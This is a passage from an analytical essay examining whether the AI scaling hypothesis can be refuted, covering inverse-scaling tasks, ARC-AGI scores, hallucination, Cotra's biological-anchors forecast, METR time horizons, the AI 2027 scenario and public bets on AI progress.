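These failures are real, but the range tested was narrow. The largest reasoning budget was 16,384 tokens, only 16 times the 1,024-token budget in the same study. Gema and colleagues found little or no decline on ordinary arithmetic tests. They also gave nine of the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks to Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, and accuracy mostly stayed level or rose with longer reasoning. All three models scored above 98 per cent on Modus Tollens. Inverse scaling in training and in inference therefore seem to have different causes.

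Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2025), in *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling*, offer a reason why some declines might not reverse. They showed that, for transformers that learn to solve linear regression problems from examples, extra inference compute can worsen performance when the training data contains too little of the skills a task needs. Critics could use this result to predict that longer reasoning will make answers worse after a needed skill is removed from the training data, and then test that prediction.

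Advocates can reply that better training removes the problem. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes audio models whose performance fell or fluctuated as they reasoned for longer, until training rewarded good reasoning steps as well as right answers. Accuracy then rose to 76.5 per cent, or 77.1 per cent with an added penalty for excess length. The best results came from reasoning chains of only 35 to 40 tokens, so they are little evidence that very long reasoning helps.

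*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) objects that earlier studies used older models. It argues that some training methods produce models that can sustain long reasoning, and that these models benefit from it on hard problems while others don't. Researchers can test this claim if they classify the models before running them on the hard problems. But the paper also says that any sound strategy improves "by definition" as it gets more compute. Under that definition, no failure could count against test-time scaling, because any strategy that failed would not be sound.

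### ARC-AGI and the limits of pretraining

The longest-running dispute of this kind concerns the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule, such as objects falling to the bottom, turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle is different, so memorising old ones should not help much.

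On the ARC-AGI puzzles, GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 per cent in 2024, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison 2024). Chollet concluded that pretraining gives a model skills but not the ability to handle new problems. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports his view that simply enlarging models had reached its limits, and adds that GPT-4.5, a much larger model, hardly improved on the puzzles. In the abstract for his 2025 talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet writes that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization".

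*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) puts the growth of base models between 2020 and early 2024 at more than 10,000-fold, while the best score by any system stayed near 34 per cent. That can't be growth in training compute since GPT-3, because even Grok 4, a later model and the largest known run, used only about 1,600 times GPT-3's compute. The count must start from a smaller model or measure something else. Systems built for the contest achieved the 34 per cent, whereas GPT-4o scored 5 per cent.

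Progress came from *test-time adaptation*, in which a system searches for a solution or retrains itself on the puzzle's own examples before answering. The top system in the 2024 contest used it to score 55.5 per cent. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the organisers' report, cited the unclaimed 600,000-dollar grand prize as strong evidence that "the solution does not yet exist".

In the same month, OpenAI's new reasoning model, o3, scored 75.7 per cent, and a second configuration that used 172 times as much compute scored 87.5 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. Chollet and colleagues estimate that the second configuration cost 20,000 dollars a puzzle. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC puzzles. The version it released in April 2025 was different and scored 53 per cent at its medium setting.

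Chollet's team then published ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles combine several rules. At least two ordinary people solved each puzzle, but in May 2025 the best AI score was 3.0 per cent, and the team treats anything under 5 per cent as noise. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 reached 37.6 per cent later that year, at 2.20 dollars a puzzle. The company Poetiq reached 54 per cent at 30 dollars a puzzle by having Gemini 3 Pro revise its solutions repeatedly. The best score passed 90 per cent in 2026.

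ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small interactive worlds without instructions. The solver must discover the goal and is scored on how efficiently it acts compared with people. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people could solve every environment, while the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent in March 2026, with a top score of about 0.5 per cent. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7 per cent on the standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test. This is the score to compare with the March results. On a harness with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed, the same model scored 99.9 per cent on the same day.

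### Whether ARC-AGI refutes scaling

A low score on each new version of the ARC test is weak evidence against scale. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that every version is meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, and that the third changed the format for the first time. The fall from over 90 per cent to 0.5 per cent therefore compares scores on different tests.

The early results on ARC-AGI-1 are better evidence. Scores changed little despite a large increase in pretraining, and Chollet had a reason to expect no upturn. However, the scoring may have hidden some progress, as exact-match scoring did in arithmetic, because a grid with one wrong cell counts as a failure. If errors were independent, raising the accuracy per cell from 99 to 99.9 per cent would raise the share of correct 900-cell grids from about 0.01 per cent to 41 per cent. Counting correct cells would show whether models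 were improving without solving more grids.

Even so, pretraining alone probably did not solve these puzzles. A large increase in compute between GPT-3 and GPT-4o raised scores on the easier test by five points, so about a year of growth at the usual fivefold rate can hardly explain most of the almost 90-point gain on the harder one.

Another kind of scale, inference compute, may have helped. The two o3 results come closest to a controlled test of this. With 172 times the compute, o3's failure rate fell from 24.3 to 12.5 per cent, which supports the claim that more inference compute helps, for one model on one test. The improvement from GPT-4o to o3 can't be attributed to inference compute alone, because OpenAI changed the training method and the training data at the same time.

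Smaller experiments better separate the effects of size and training. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) tested three sizes of the text model LongT5 on ARC. When the models were not retrained on each puzzle, the larger ones scored higher. Retraining raised the middle-sized model's score by 300 per cent, the small one's by 240 per cent and the large one's by 140 per cent. The middle-sized model had also trained on more ARC data than the others. So size helped, but practice on similar puzzles and retraining on each new one helped at least as much.

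A recent result shows that better methods can do much to make up for a model's smaller size. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) reports that ARC Prize tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, on ARC-AGI-2, and that it scored 42.36 per cent at 45 cents a puzzle. It scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5 with less than a sixth of GPT-3's parameters. But a model of that size matches GPT-3's training compute once it has been trained on about 2 trillion tokens, so the result doesn't show that little compute is enough.

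ARC-AGI therefore counts against the capability version when "scale" means pretraining alone. It is not evidence against the loss version, which does not predict puzzle performance. An advocate who counts reinforcement learning and inference compute as scale can claim the later scores as a success, but we can't tell from the published results how much of the gain came from compute and how much from new methods.

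### Persistent factual errors

Language models still state falsehoods fluently, a fault known as *hallucination*, which critics often cite as something scale has failed to fix. The best early evidence was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Larger models gave fewer correct answers, which McKenzie and colleagues classify as unwanted imitation because the models had learned the misconceptions. However, Wei and colleagues list TruthfulQA among the tasks on which others had already seen a U-shaped curve, where accuracy falls and then rises as models grow.

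TruthfulQA also covers only one kind of error, repeating popular myths. Models can also invent facts when they have no information, as Grok 3 did with an earthquake. The number of invented facts depends on what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. Suppose a small model knows the answers to 30 questions out of 100 and a large one knows 60. If both guess wrongly on the rest, they make 70 and 40 errors. If the small model is then trained to decline most questions it can't answer, it might make only 10 errors, fewer than the large model, even though it knows no more than before.

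The capability version predicts that larger models make fewer mistakes, so an occasional glaring error from a very large model is compatible with it. Hallucination would be a strong counterexample if models of one family, trained to guess or decline in the same way, made false statements at the same rate across a thousandfold range of compute.

### Physics in generated video

In a more controlled test in 2024, Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained video generators on simulated objects that moved and collided according to simple physical laws, then tried larger models and more data. The models predicted new cases within the range of their training almost perfectly. They also got better with scale at new combinations of familiar elements, the sort of skill Scott Alexander had bet image generators would gain. They failed on cases outside the training range at every scale tested.

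They proposed that the models imitated the closest training example instead of learning the law. If a model has seen balls moving at one to four metres a second and is given one moving at six, it might slow the ball to a familiar speed. More videos of the same slow balls would not help, so this result is a stronger candidate than most for a lasting counterexample.

It is less clear how much the finding applies to commercial systems. Their developers train on far more varied video, so a situation that was new to a small model may be familiar to a large one. Scale could then make failures rarer without teaching the model any physics. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) says that leading generators such as Sora and Veo now show physical coherence that nobody built in. But when a generated apple falls, it is unclear whether the model has learned how objects move or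 is only following the text prompt. A test would need motions known to be absent from the training data, which outsiders can't check for a commercial model.

| Task | Compute range tested | What happened next | Version affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 11 Inverse Scaling Prize tasks | Training: 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP | At 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, six turned upwards, one rose throughout and four kept getting worse; one worked example made those four U-shaped or flat | Capability, for bare prompts |
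| Memo Trap | Training: up to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and GPT-4 (undisclosed) | Slight recovery on PaLM; GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model; o3 and o4-mini improved with longer reasoning | Capability |
| Counting fruit among distractors | Inference: up to a budget of 16,384 tokens | Claude Opus 4 got worse; o3 stayed almost level | Capability, for inference compute |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Training: GPT-3 to GPT-4o | 0 to 5 per cent; o3 then scored 75.7 and 87.5 with a new method and more inference compute | Capability, for pretraining alone |
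| ARC-AGI-2 | Undisclosed | 3.0 per cent in May 2025; over 90 in 2026 | None clearly, since method and compute changed together |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Undisclosed | About 0.5 per cent in March 2026; 62.7 in September on the standard harness | None clearly, for the same reason |
| TruthfulQA | Training: language models up to 2022 | Larger models did worse at first; the curve later became U-shaped | Capability |
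| Simulated physics outside the training range | Training: small video models of several sizes | Commercial models look more coherent; whether they have learned the laws is unsettled | Capability, and general-AI if it requires such generalisation |

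## Forecasts tied to a compute budget or a date

The general-AI version becomes refutable when it sets a limit, which can be an amount of compute or a date. A missed forecast means something different in each case.

Suppose an advocate predicts that a training run of 10^29 FLOP will produce general AI. The largest known run, for Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a run will reach 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2028, so she can also predict general AI by then. If 2029 begins without it and the largest run has used 10^28 FLOP, her date was wrong, but her compute threshold is untested. She may have misjudged only investment or the supply of chips. If a laboratory does use 10^29 FLOP and gets no general AI, her claim about scaling has failed, unless the run lacked something else it needed, such as suitable data.

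A predicted date therefore combines a compute requirement with a forecast of how fast compute will grow, and that forecast is one more auxiliary assumption to blame if the prediction fails. In the discussion of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, one contributor estimated that *transformative AI* (AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution) would require about 10^32 FLOP, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, and gave it a 2 per cent chance of arriving before 2030. Another contributor pointed to a model with a median requirement of 10^31 FLOP that gave 28 per cent. The tenfold difference in compute is too small to explain that gap, so most of it must come from different expectations about compute growth and algorithmic progress, or from different definitions of transformative AI.

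Forecasts tied to a date are easier to check than forecasts tied to compute, because laboratories often keep the compute of their largest runs secret. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defines the prediction precisely enough to test and gives it about a 6 per cent chance of coming true. If the prediction is wrong, that will reflect badly on Anthropic's forecasting but will be only weak evidence about scaling, because it doesn't specify an amount of compute.

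### From the brain to a date

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote the best-known forecast that starts from compute, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She estimated when a developer could first afford to train a transformative model. She took the human brain as proof that some amount of compute is enough and made six guesses at the amount, all assuming the algorithms of 2020. The table gives the weight she put on each guess, with the medians from Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*.

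| Anchor | Basis for the estimate | Median, in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network of roughly brain size that learns from seconds or minutes of experience at a time | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | The brain-sized network, learning from hours or days at a time | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
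| Long horizon | The same network, learning from months or years at a time | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these is enough | | | 10% |

The *horizon* is the amount of experience a model needs before its trainers can tell whether a change to it helped. For predicting text it is about one word, and for learning to run a research project it might be months. Cotra called it her biggest source of uncertainty. It enters through this formula:

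Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the compute the model uses to handle as much data as a person handles in one second, and H is the horizon in seconds. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of training examples that a model of that size needs. Cotra put F at about 10^16 FLOP and P at about 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain. If the model needs one example per parameter and the horizon is 30 seconds, training takes about 9 × 10^31 FLOP, close to her median for the short horizon. With a horizon of one year, training would take a million times as much compute.

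Cotra then lowered the probability that a transformative model would need relatively little compute. DeepMind had trained AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, with about 10^23 FLOP for roughly a million dollars. She reasoned that if that were enough for a transformative model, some company would already have built one. She therefore set the probability of any requirement below 10^23 FLOP to zero and reduced the probabilities between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP, with smaller reductions for larger requirements. This removed about 30 per cent of the lifetime anchor's distribution and 10 per cent of the short horizon anchor's. Such a forecast can become gradually less plausible as developers use more compute without building a transformative model.

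Finally, Cotra estimated when a developer could pay for each amount of compute. She assumed that spending on the largest run would double every two years from 2025, up to 1 per cent of the largest economy's output. She expected the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen about a millionfold, and better algorithms to halve the compute needed every two to three years. Together, these rates make effective compute grow about 2.5-fold a year.

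Her model gave transformative AI a probability of about 8 per cent before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100, with a median of 2052, which she rounded to 2050. As a forecast of dates, this is hard to refute by waiting, because it gives a 22 per cent chance that nothing transformative arrives this century. An arrival before 2030 would be stronger evidence against it. Holden Karnofsky, also at Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard, but argued in the Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method was useful for setting limits on the date.

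### What went wrong in the middle

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander found most of the premises of Cotra's forecast right. Progress since 2020 had come largely from compute, researchers could express gains from better algorithms as a multiple of compute, and Cotra's estimates of spending growth and falling prices were nearly right. But most forecasters now expected general AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, so her date looked about twenty years too late.

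He blamed her estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would add about 30 per cent a year to the value of each unit of compute, but the actual figure was about 200 per cent, a tripling. In her main source, Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match the accuracy that the image classifier AlexNet reached in 2012 had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving time of two to three years because researchers could optimise directly for a narrow, well-defined test but not for transformative AI. Later research found that progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. She had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

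According to Alexander, effective compute actually grew 10.7-fold a year, with physical compute growing 3.6-fold and algorithms improving threefold. He also gives 3.6 as the growth Cotra expected, which looks like a slip. *Takeoff speeds update*, a post that revises Tom Davidson's later version of her model, puts the older assumption at about 2.5-fold and the measured growth at about 12-fold.

The post also lowered its estimate of the compute needed for general AI from 10^36 to about 10^32 effective FLOP, on the grounds that existing systems could already automate between 1 and 10 per cent of AI research tasks. The table below uses simple division to separate the effects of the two changes. It starts from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP in mid-2020 and finds the year in which effective compute reaches each requirement.

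| Growth in effective compute per year | 10^36 FLOP needed | 10^32 FLOP needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (Cotra's assumptions) | 2052 | 2042 |
| 5.6-fold (her growth in physical compute, but algorithms improving threefold) | 2037 | 2032 |
| 10.7-fold (the growth Alexander reports) | 2033 | 2029 |

This calculation is cruder than any of the published models. It leaves out the burst of spending that Cotra expected before 2025 and any help that AI gives to AI research. But correcting algorithmic progress alone brings the date forward by 15 years, more than any other single correction. Alexander is right that this parameter caused the most error, but he overstates a little when he says that correcting it alone would have brought the forecast "very close". Using Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time without lengthening it would have given a date of about 2046.

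Blaming one parameter also assumes that Cotra would have kept the others if this one had produced a surprisingly early date. Several of those were uncertain enough that she could have changed them. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research changed the settings in her code and got a median of 2030 or earlier. Alexander quotes his complaint that the model was overconfident because it used single fixed values for algorithmic progress and compute prices instead of ranges.

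Alexander judged the 2052 date against newer forecasts because no event has refuted it. He reports that the corrected model gives 2030, which "matches the current vibes", but agreement with current opinion is not a successful prediction. The record so far supports Cotra's claims about what would drive progress, but her compute thresholds are mostly untested.

Faster algorithms do bring some of those tests closer. If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold each year, Grok 4's training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP was equivalent to about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is 12 times the median of the lifetime anchor, and no transformative model resulted. At Cotra's slower rate, the same run was equivalent to only about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, which is below the median. So the estimate of algorithmic progress affects both whether a threshold has been crossed and when.

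The largest training run that Epoch thinks feasible by 2030 is 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which would be equivalent to about 10^34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms if algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year. This is above the medians of the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors, which together get 35 per cent of the weight in Cotra's forecast. If a run of that size didn't produce transformative AI, that would be strong evidence against all three. A defender could reply, as Cotra warned, that efficiency gains measured on today's tasks may not carry over to transformative ones.

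Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy offers a checkpoint that could be reached sooner. His best guess is that an AI able to perform all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times the effective compute of one that could readily perform 20 per cent of them, weighted by economic value. If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, developers would use up that 10,000-fold budget about four years after a system reached 20 per cent.

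### Two forecasts of compute

Forecasts of inputs, such as compute, can fail without refuting the scaling hypothesis. In 2018, OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing about 11.5-fold a year. Epoch AI later found this rate too high, with evidence that the trend was already breaking when OpenAI published it. If compute had grown at that rate from GPT-3 onwards, the largest run in mid-2025 would have used about 6 × 10^28 FLOP, about 120 times as much as Grok 4.

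Some people who believed that compute was doubling every 3.4 months became pessimistic about AI. They calculated that a training run would cost about a trillion dollars by 2025, concluded that growth in compute had to stop before then, and expected AI investment to collapse unless general AI came first. They were right that nobody could sustain that trend. But compute had been growing more slowly than they thought, so it could keep growing for longer. The progress they had seen had also taken less compute than they thought, which made the returns to scale look better.

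Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, did better in his 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*. He predicted that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Grok 2, trained in 2024, used about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) ranks this among his most impressive predictions. The reviewer spent about an hour judging 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024, mostly by intuition, and rated 19 entirely correct. He also thought Kokotajlo had underestimated what the models would be able to do, so a forecaster can predict compute well and still misjudge the capabilities that result.

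### Counting orders of magnitude to 2027

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called general AI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, describes his method as counting orders of magnitude of effective compute, with training compute and better algorithms each adding half an order of magnitude a year. Aschenbrenner then adds gains from "unhobbling", which means removing obstacles to using what a model has already learned, for example by training it on human feedback.

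Aschenbrenner's 2027 forecast implies a compute budget. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) quotes an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, released in March 2023. Four orders of magnitude more by 2027 is about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, counted with GPT-4's algorithms and before any unhobbling. The contributor who expected transformative AI at 10^32 FLOP also counted with 2023 algorithms, so his requirement is 500 times as large. If effective compute reaches 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2027 and no system can do an AI researcher's work, Aschenbrenner's budget was too small.

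*Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's main predictions as of June 2026 and states what evidence would change four of the grades.

| Prediction | Grade | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Models outpace college graduates across knowledge work by 2025 or 2026 | On track | Wrong if, by the end of 2026, models can't finish most representative entry-level tasks without human correction |
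| Effective compute grows by about one order of magnitude a year | On track | Wrong if the next generation is more than one order below the trend, or a major laboratory publicly abandons scaling |
| Investment accelerates towards a trillion dollars | On track, and ahead of his projections | None stated |
| Open models fade, and secret algorithms protect the American lead | Wrong | Open if the lag grows beyond about 18 months for two generations, or if the open models depend largely on copying the outputs of closed ones and developers manage to block this |
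| General AI by 2027 | Open | Wrong if, by 1 January 2028, no system has demonstrably automated a "meaningful fraction" of AI research engineering |
| The US government starts a formal general-AI project by 2027 or 2028 | Open | None stated |
| An intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029 | Too early | None stated |
| Superintelligence and a decisive strategic advantage in the 2030s | Too early | None stated |

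The grader used an AI model for much of the research and drafting and runs the website that publishes the grades, so the grades need checking against other evidence. The grade for effective compute is the best supported. Alexander reports annual growth of 3.6-fold for compute and threefold for algorithms, or 0.56 and 0.48 orders of magnitude. The grade for open models is less certain. The scorecard puts them three to six months behind the best closed models, and the forecasting group AI Futures Project cites a gap of about seven months between the best Chinese and American models. Both gaps are much shorter than 18 months, but a reader objected that open models were still too weak to remove the American advantage. The grader conceded that "fading" and "no lasting advantage" are separate claims and that the second might still be undecided.

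The condition for general AI is the only one in the table that bears directly on the general-AI version, and its author has not yet defined "meaningful fraction". The definition matters because estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies differ so much. AI Futures Project reports a lower bound of about 1.04 times and an average of four times from a survey of Anthropic's staff.

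The condition for effective compute mixes two kinds of evidence. One is a measurement showing a model far below the trend. The other is a laboratory's decision to abandon scaling, which it might make because it had run out of money.

### Task length over time

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do without help, measures progress by the *50 per cent time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person takes. METR reported in 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives the following values from a revised set of tasks.

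| Model | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes |

The time horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole series, but every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A flat line above that level could therefore result from the test's limits.

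A plot of horizon against date reflects progress from all causes. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute made the horizon ten times longer. If compute grew fivefold a year, the horizon would double about every five months. If compute growth then fell to 1.5-fold a year, the doubling time would rise to about 20 months, even though the relation between compute and horizon had not changed. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) has this problem. It extrapolates a 170-day doubling time to reach month-long tasks in about four years, but predicts that compute growth will start to slow towards the end of that period.

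The opposite error is also possible. The trend can steepen without larger pretraining runs, as comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4.5 showed for Epoch's index.

AI Futures Project's forecasting model treats the horizon as a function of effective compute and extrapolates to the point where AI can replace human programmers. To calculate effective compute, researchers compare how much training different algorithms need to reach the same capability, so they need a measure of capability first. If they used the horizon, a smooth relation between horizon and effective compute would be partly built in. The group also says that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". A cleaner test would be to train models of several sizes with one method, record the FLOP for each, and measure their horizons.

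Alexander said that METR's results rule out Cotra's anchor based on a horizon of seconds, because AI already completes tasks of that length. However, Cotra's horizon is the length of experience a model learns from, while METR's is the length of task it can finish. Cotra thought that skills learned over short horizons might transfer to longer tasks. The test of her short-horizon anchor is whether general AI appears at around 10^32 FLOP.

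### How AI 2027 has fared

Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and others wrote *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, uses AI to automate its own research. Lifland said on the podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the scenario's overall dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. He accepted that each added detail made the scenario less likely, but thought it was still worth offering specific hypotheses.

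In the AI 2027 scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain trains a model with 10^27 FLOP by late 2025 and then builds data centres that can train one with 10^28. Grok 4 was trained with half of 10^27 FLOP. The scenario also forecast that AI agents would score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, by mid-2025. According to *Checking in on AI-2027*, Claude Opus 4.1 had reached 80 per cent by August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 82 per cent in September.

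In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put progress on the scenario's quantitative measures at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. In August, the group put it at roughly 70 to 90 per cent. The two figures are not directly comparable, because by August the group had dropped older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025 and the compute figures for late 2025. The group's worst quantitative miss was public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey it used. The group also found no sign that China had merged its AI projects as the scenario described, and thought security at the leading American companies was below the level it had forecast.

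The group calculates that an *Automated Coder* would arrive in mid-2027 if progress ran at 75 per cent of the scenario's pace. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful for programming that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using it. Kokotajlo puts its arrival in early 2028 if progress ran at 60 per cent of that pace.

The group also has a method that uses no compute figure. It assumes that the speed-up AI gives to programmers, minus one, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's medians are a speed-up of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 for the Automated Coder. The speed-up minus one therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months and gives a date in spring 2028. Starting from the lower bound of 1.04 for today's speed-up would take nearly four years.

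In its August update, the group says all its forecasts now assume AI development proceeds as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. If regulators or the companies hold development back and the Automated Coder doesn't arrive by 2028, the forecasters can fairly say their condition was not met. Testing the claim about scaling will then require knowing how much compute the companies had used.

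## Stated refutation criteria and public bets

Even if a forecast specifies a date or a compute budget, people may not accept that it has failed. A few people on both sides of the scaling dispute have said in advance which results would count against their views, and some have bet money on the outcome.

### Six meanings of "scaling breaks down"

In 2024 the press reported that new base models at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had improved disappointingly little. Leon Lang objected that the claim that scaling was breaking down could mean six very different things.

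| What "scaling breaks down" could mean | The record to late 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. After subtracting the unpredictable part of the text, loss no longer follows a straight line on logarithmic axes. | Published tests show no clear bend, but they stop at roughly 7 × 10^22 FLOP. |
| 2. The line stays straight, but performance on tasks stops improving. | False for the best scores overall. Nearly true of ARC-AGI-1 between GPT-3 and GPT-4o. |
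| 3. Performance improves, but so slowly that the money is better spent on something else. | Partly borne out for pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. |
| 4. One or more of these happens, and synthetic or better data do not help. | Small experiments count against it, since generated reasoning kept a model improving after its raw text ran out. |
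| 5. Neither pretrained models, reasoning models nor agents gain reasonably from more scale. | Evidence against it includes o3, which failed half as many ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with 172 times the compute per answer. |
| 6. Nothing that developers can scale up in two or three years will succeed well enough to justify clusters costing about $100 billion. | Undecided until about 2027, though the industry is still increasing its spending. |

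Reading 1 depends on the floor subtracted from the loss. Suppose the true floor is 1.19 nats and the loss above it shrinks with an exponent of 0.154. Starting from GPT-3's loss of 1.73, every 32-fold increase in compute multiplies the loss above the floor by 0.59, which gives a straight line on a log-log plot. An analyst who wrongly puts the floor at 1.00 will find that the remainder shrinks to 0.69 of its size in the first step but only to 0.74 in the next, and would report a breakdown although the law had not changed.

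One commenter ranked Lang's readings by how strongly each would count against the scaling hypothesis, which the commenter took to mean that more compute and data reliably make AI better at economically important work. In this ranking, readings 4 to 6 would falsify the hypothesis, and reading 3 would be the strongest evidence short of that, followed by 2 and then 1. This order suits the capability version of the hypothesis but not the loss version, which only reading 1 contradicts.

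The commenter's verdict on reading 6 is also too strong, because models could improve steadily at useful work and still not earn back $100 billion. A shortage of electricity could also stop the project. Building the cluster wouldn't confirm the hypothesis either, since investors may just be optimistic. But the commenter was right to ask for the same precision from people who say scaling works.

*Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes a wager on a claim related to reading 6. The sceptic pays $5,000 if there is no crash by the end of 2026 and receives $25,000 if there is one, which implies a probability of about 17 per cent. A crash means that at least two of three figures fall below these levels: $1.6 billion for OpenAI's annual revenue, $400 million for Anthropic's, and $8.5 billion for Nvidia's data-centre revenue in any quarter. These figures measure demand for AI, and companies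 could keep selling existing models long after larger ones had stopped being better.

### Criteria in the Aaronson-Pinker debate

In June 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the psychologist Steven Pinker argued about what larger language models would show. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson (2022) expected to know "vastly more" by the end of the decade, including whether the models had developed effective representations of the world and of themselves, and whether they could reject absurd premises, avoid contradicting themselves, and produce original proofs and scientific hypotheses.

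These are good questions, but Aaronson attached no scores to them, so an advocate and a critic could look at the same model in 2030 and disagree about the answers. He also expected developers to "tweak" the models as well as scale them, so success would not show that scale was responsible.

Aaronson was more specific about what would count as superintelligence: an AI that said whatever Albert Einstein would say, but thought a thousand times faster. Given the physics that Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours. Pinker replied that a thousandfold speed-up hardly matters when the number of possible theories grows exponentially, and that experiments would still take as long as before. Aaronson answered that he was speeding up an AI that already had Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts. A laboratory could turn this into a real test by training a model only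 on text written before 1905, though there may be too little of it to train a large model.

Pinker declined to name a criterion because he thought it wrong to settle a scientific question with a single benchmark chosen once and for all. He separated the scientific question of whether people use language as GPT-3 does from the engineering question of whether scaling is the way to build better AI. He already had evidence that people don't use language that way, and a better score would not remove it. GPT-3 had trained on half a trillion words, equivalent to about 10,000 years of continuous speech, whereas children talk fairly well after three years. He saw the trick questions that Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis put to the models as one kind of probe among many.

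On the engineering question, he thought "general intelligence" was meaningless because there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. If he is right, giving the general-AI version a compute budget would not make it testable. Its advocates would have to replace "general AI" with a list of tasks, as most people who later made bets did.

Pinker admitted that the models had refuted his intuitions about what large networks could do. He also said that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email because it extrapolated text and had no way to represent what a writer intends. Many people now use chatbots for email, which counts against this explanation, but he could attribute the change to the extra training developers give chatbots to follow instructions.

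### Who has named a criterion

Marcus has named more criteria than anyone else in the dispute. In 2022 he wrote that he could retire if large language models, without help from symbolic systems, ever became good at understanding the physical and psychological world. He gave no test for that, but he and Davis had drawn up five benchmarks for general AI. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, proposed that a system should pass at least three of the five. Marcus had first offered Musk a $100,000 bet.

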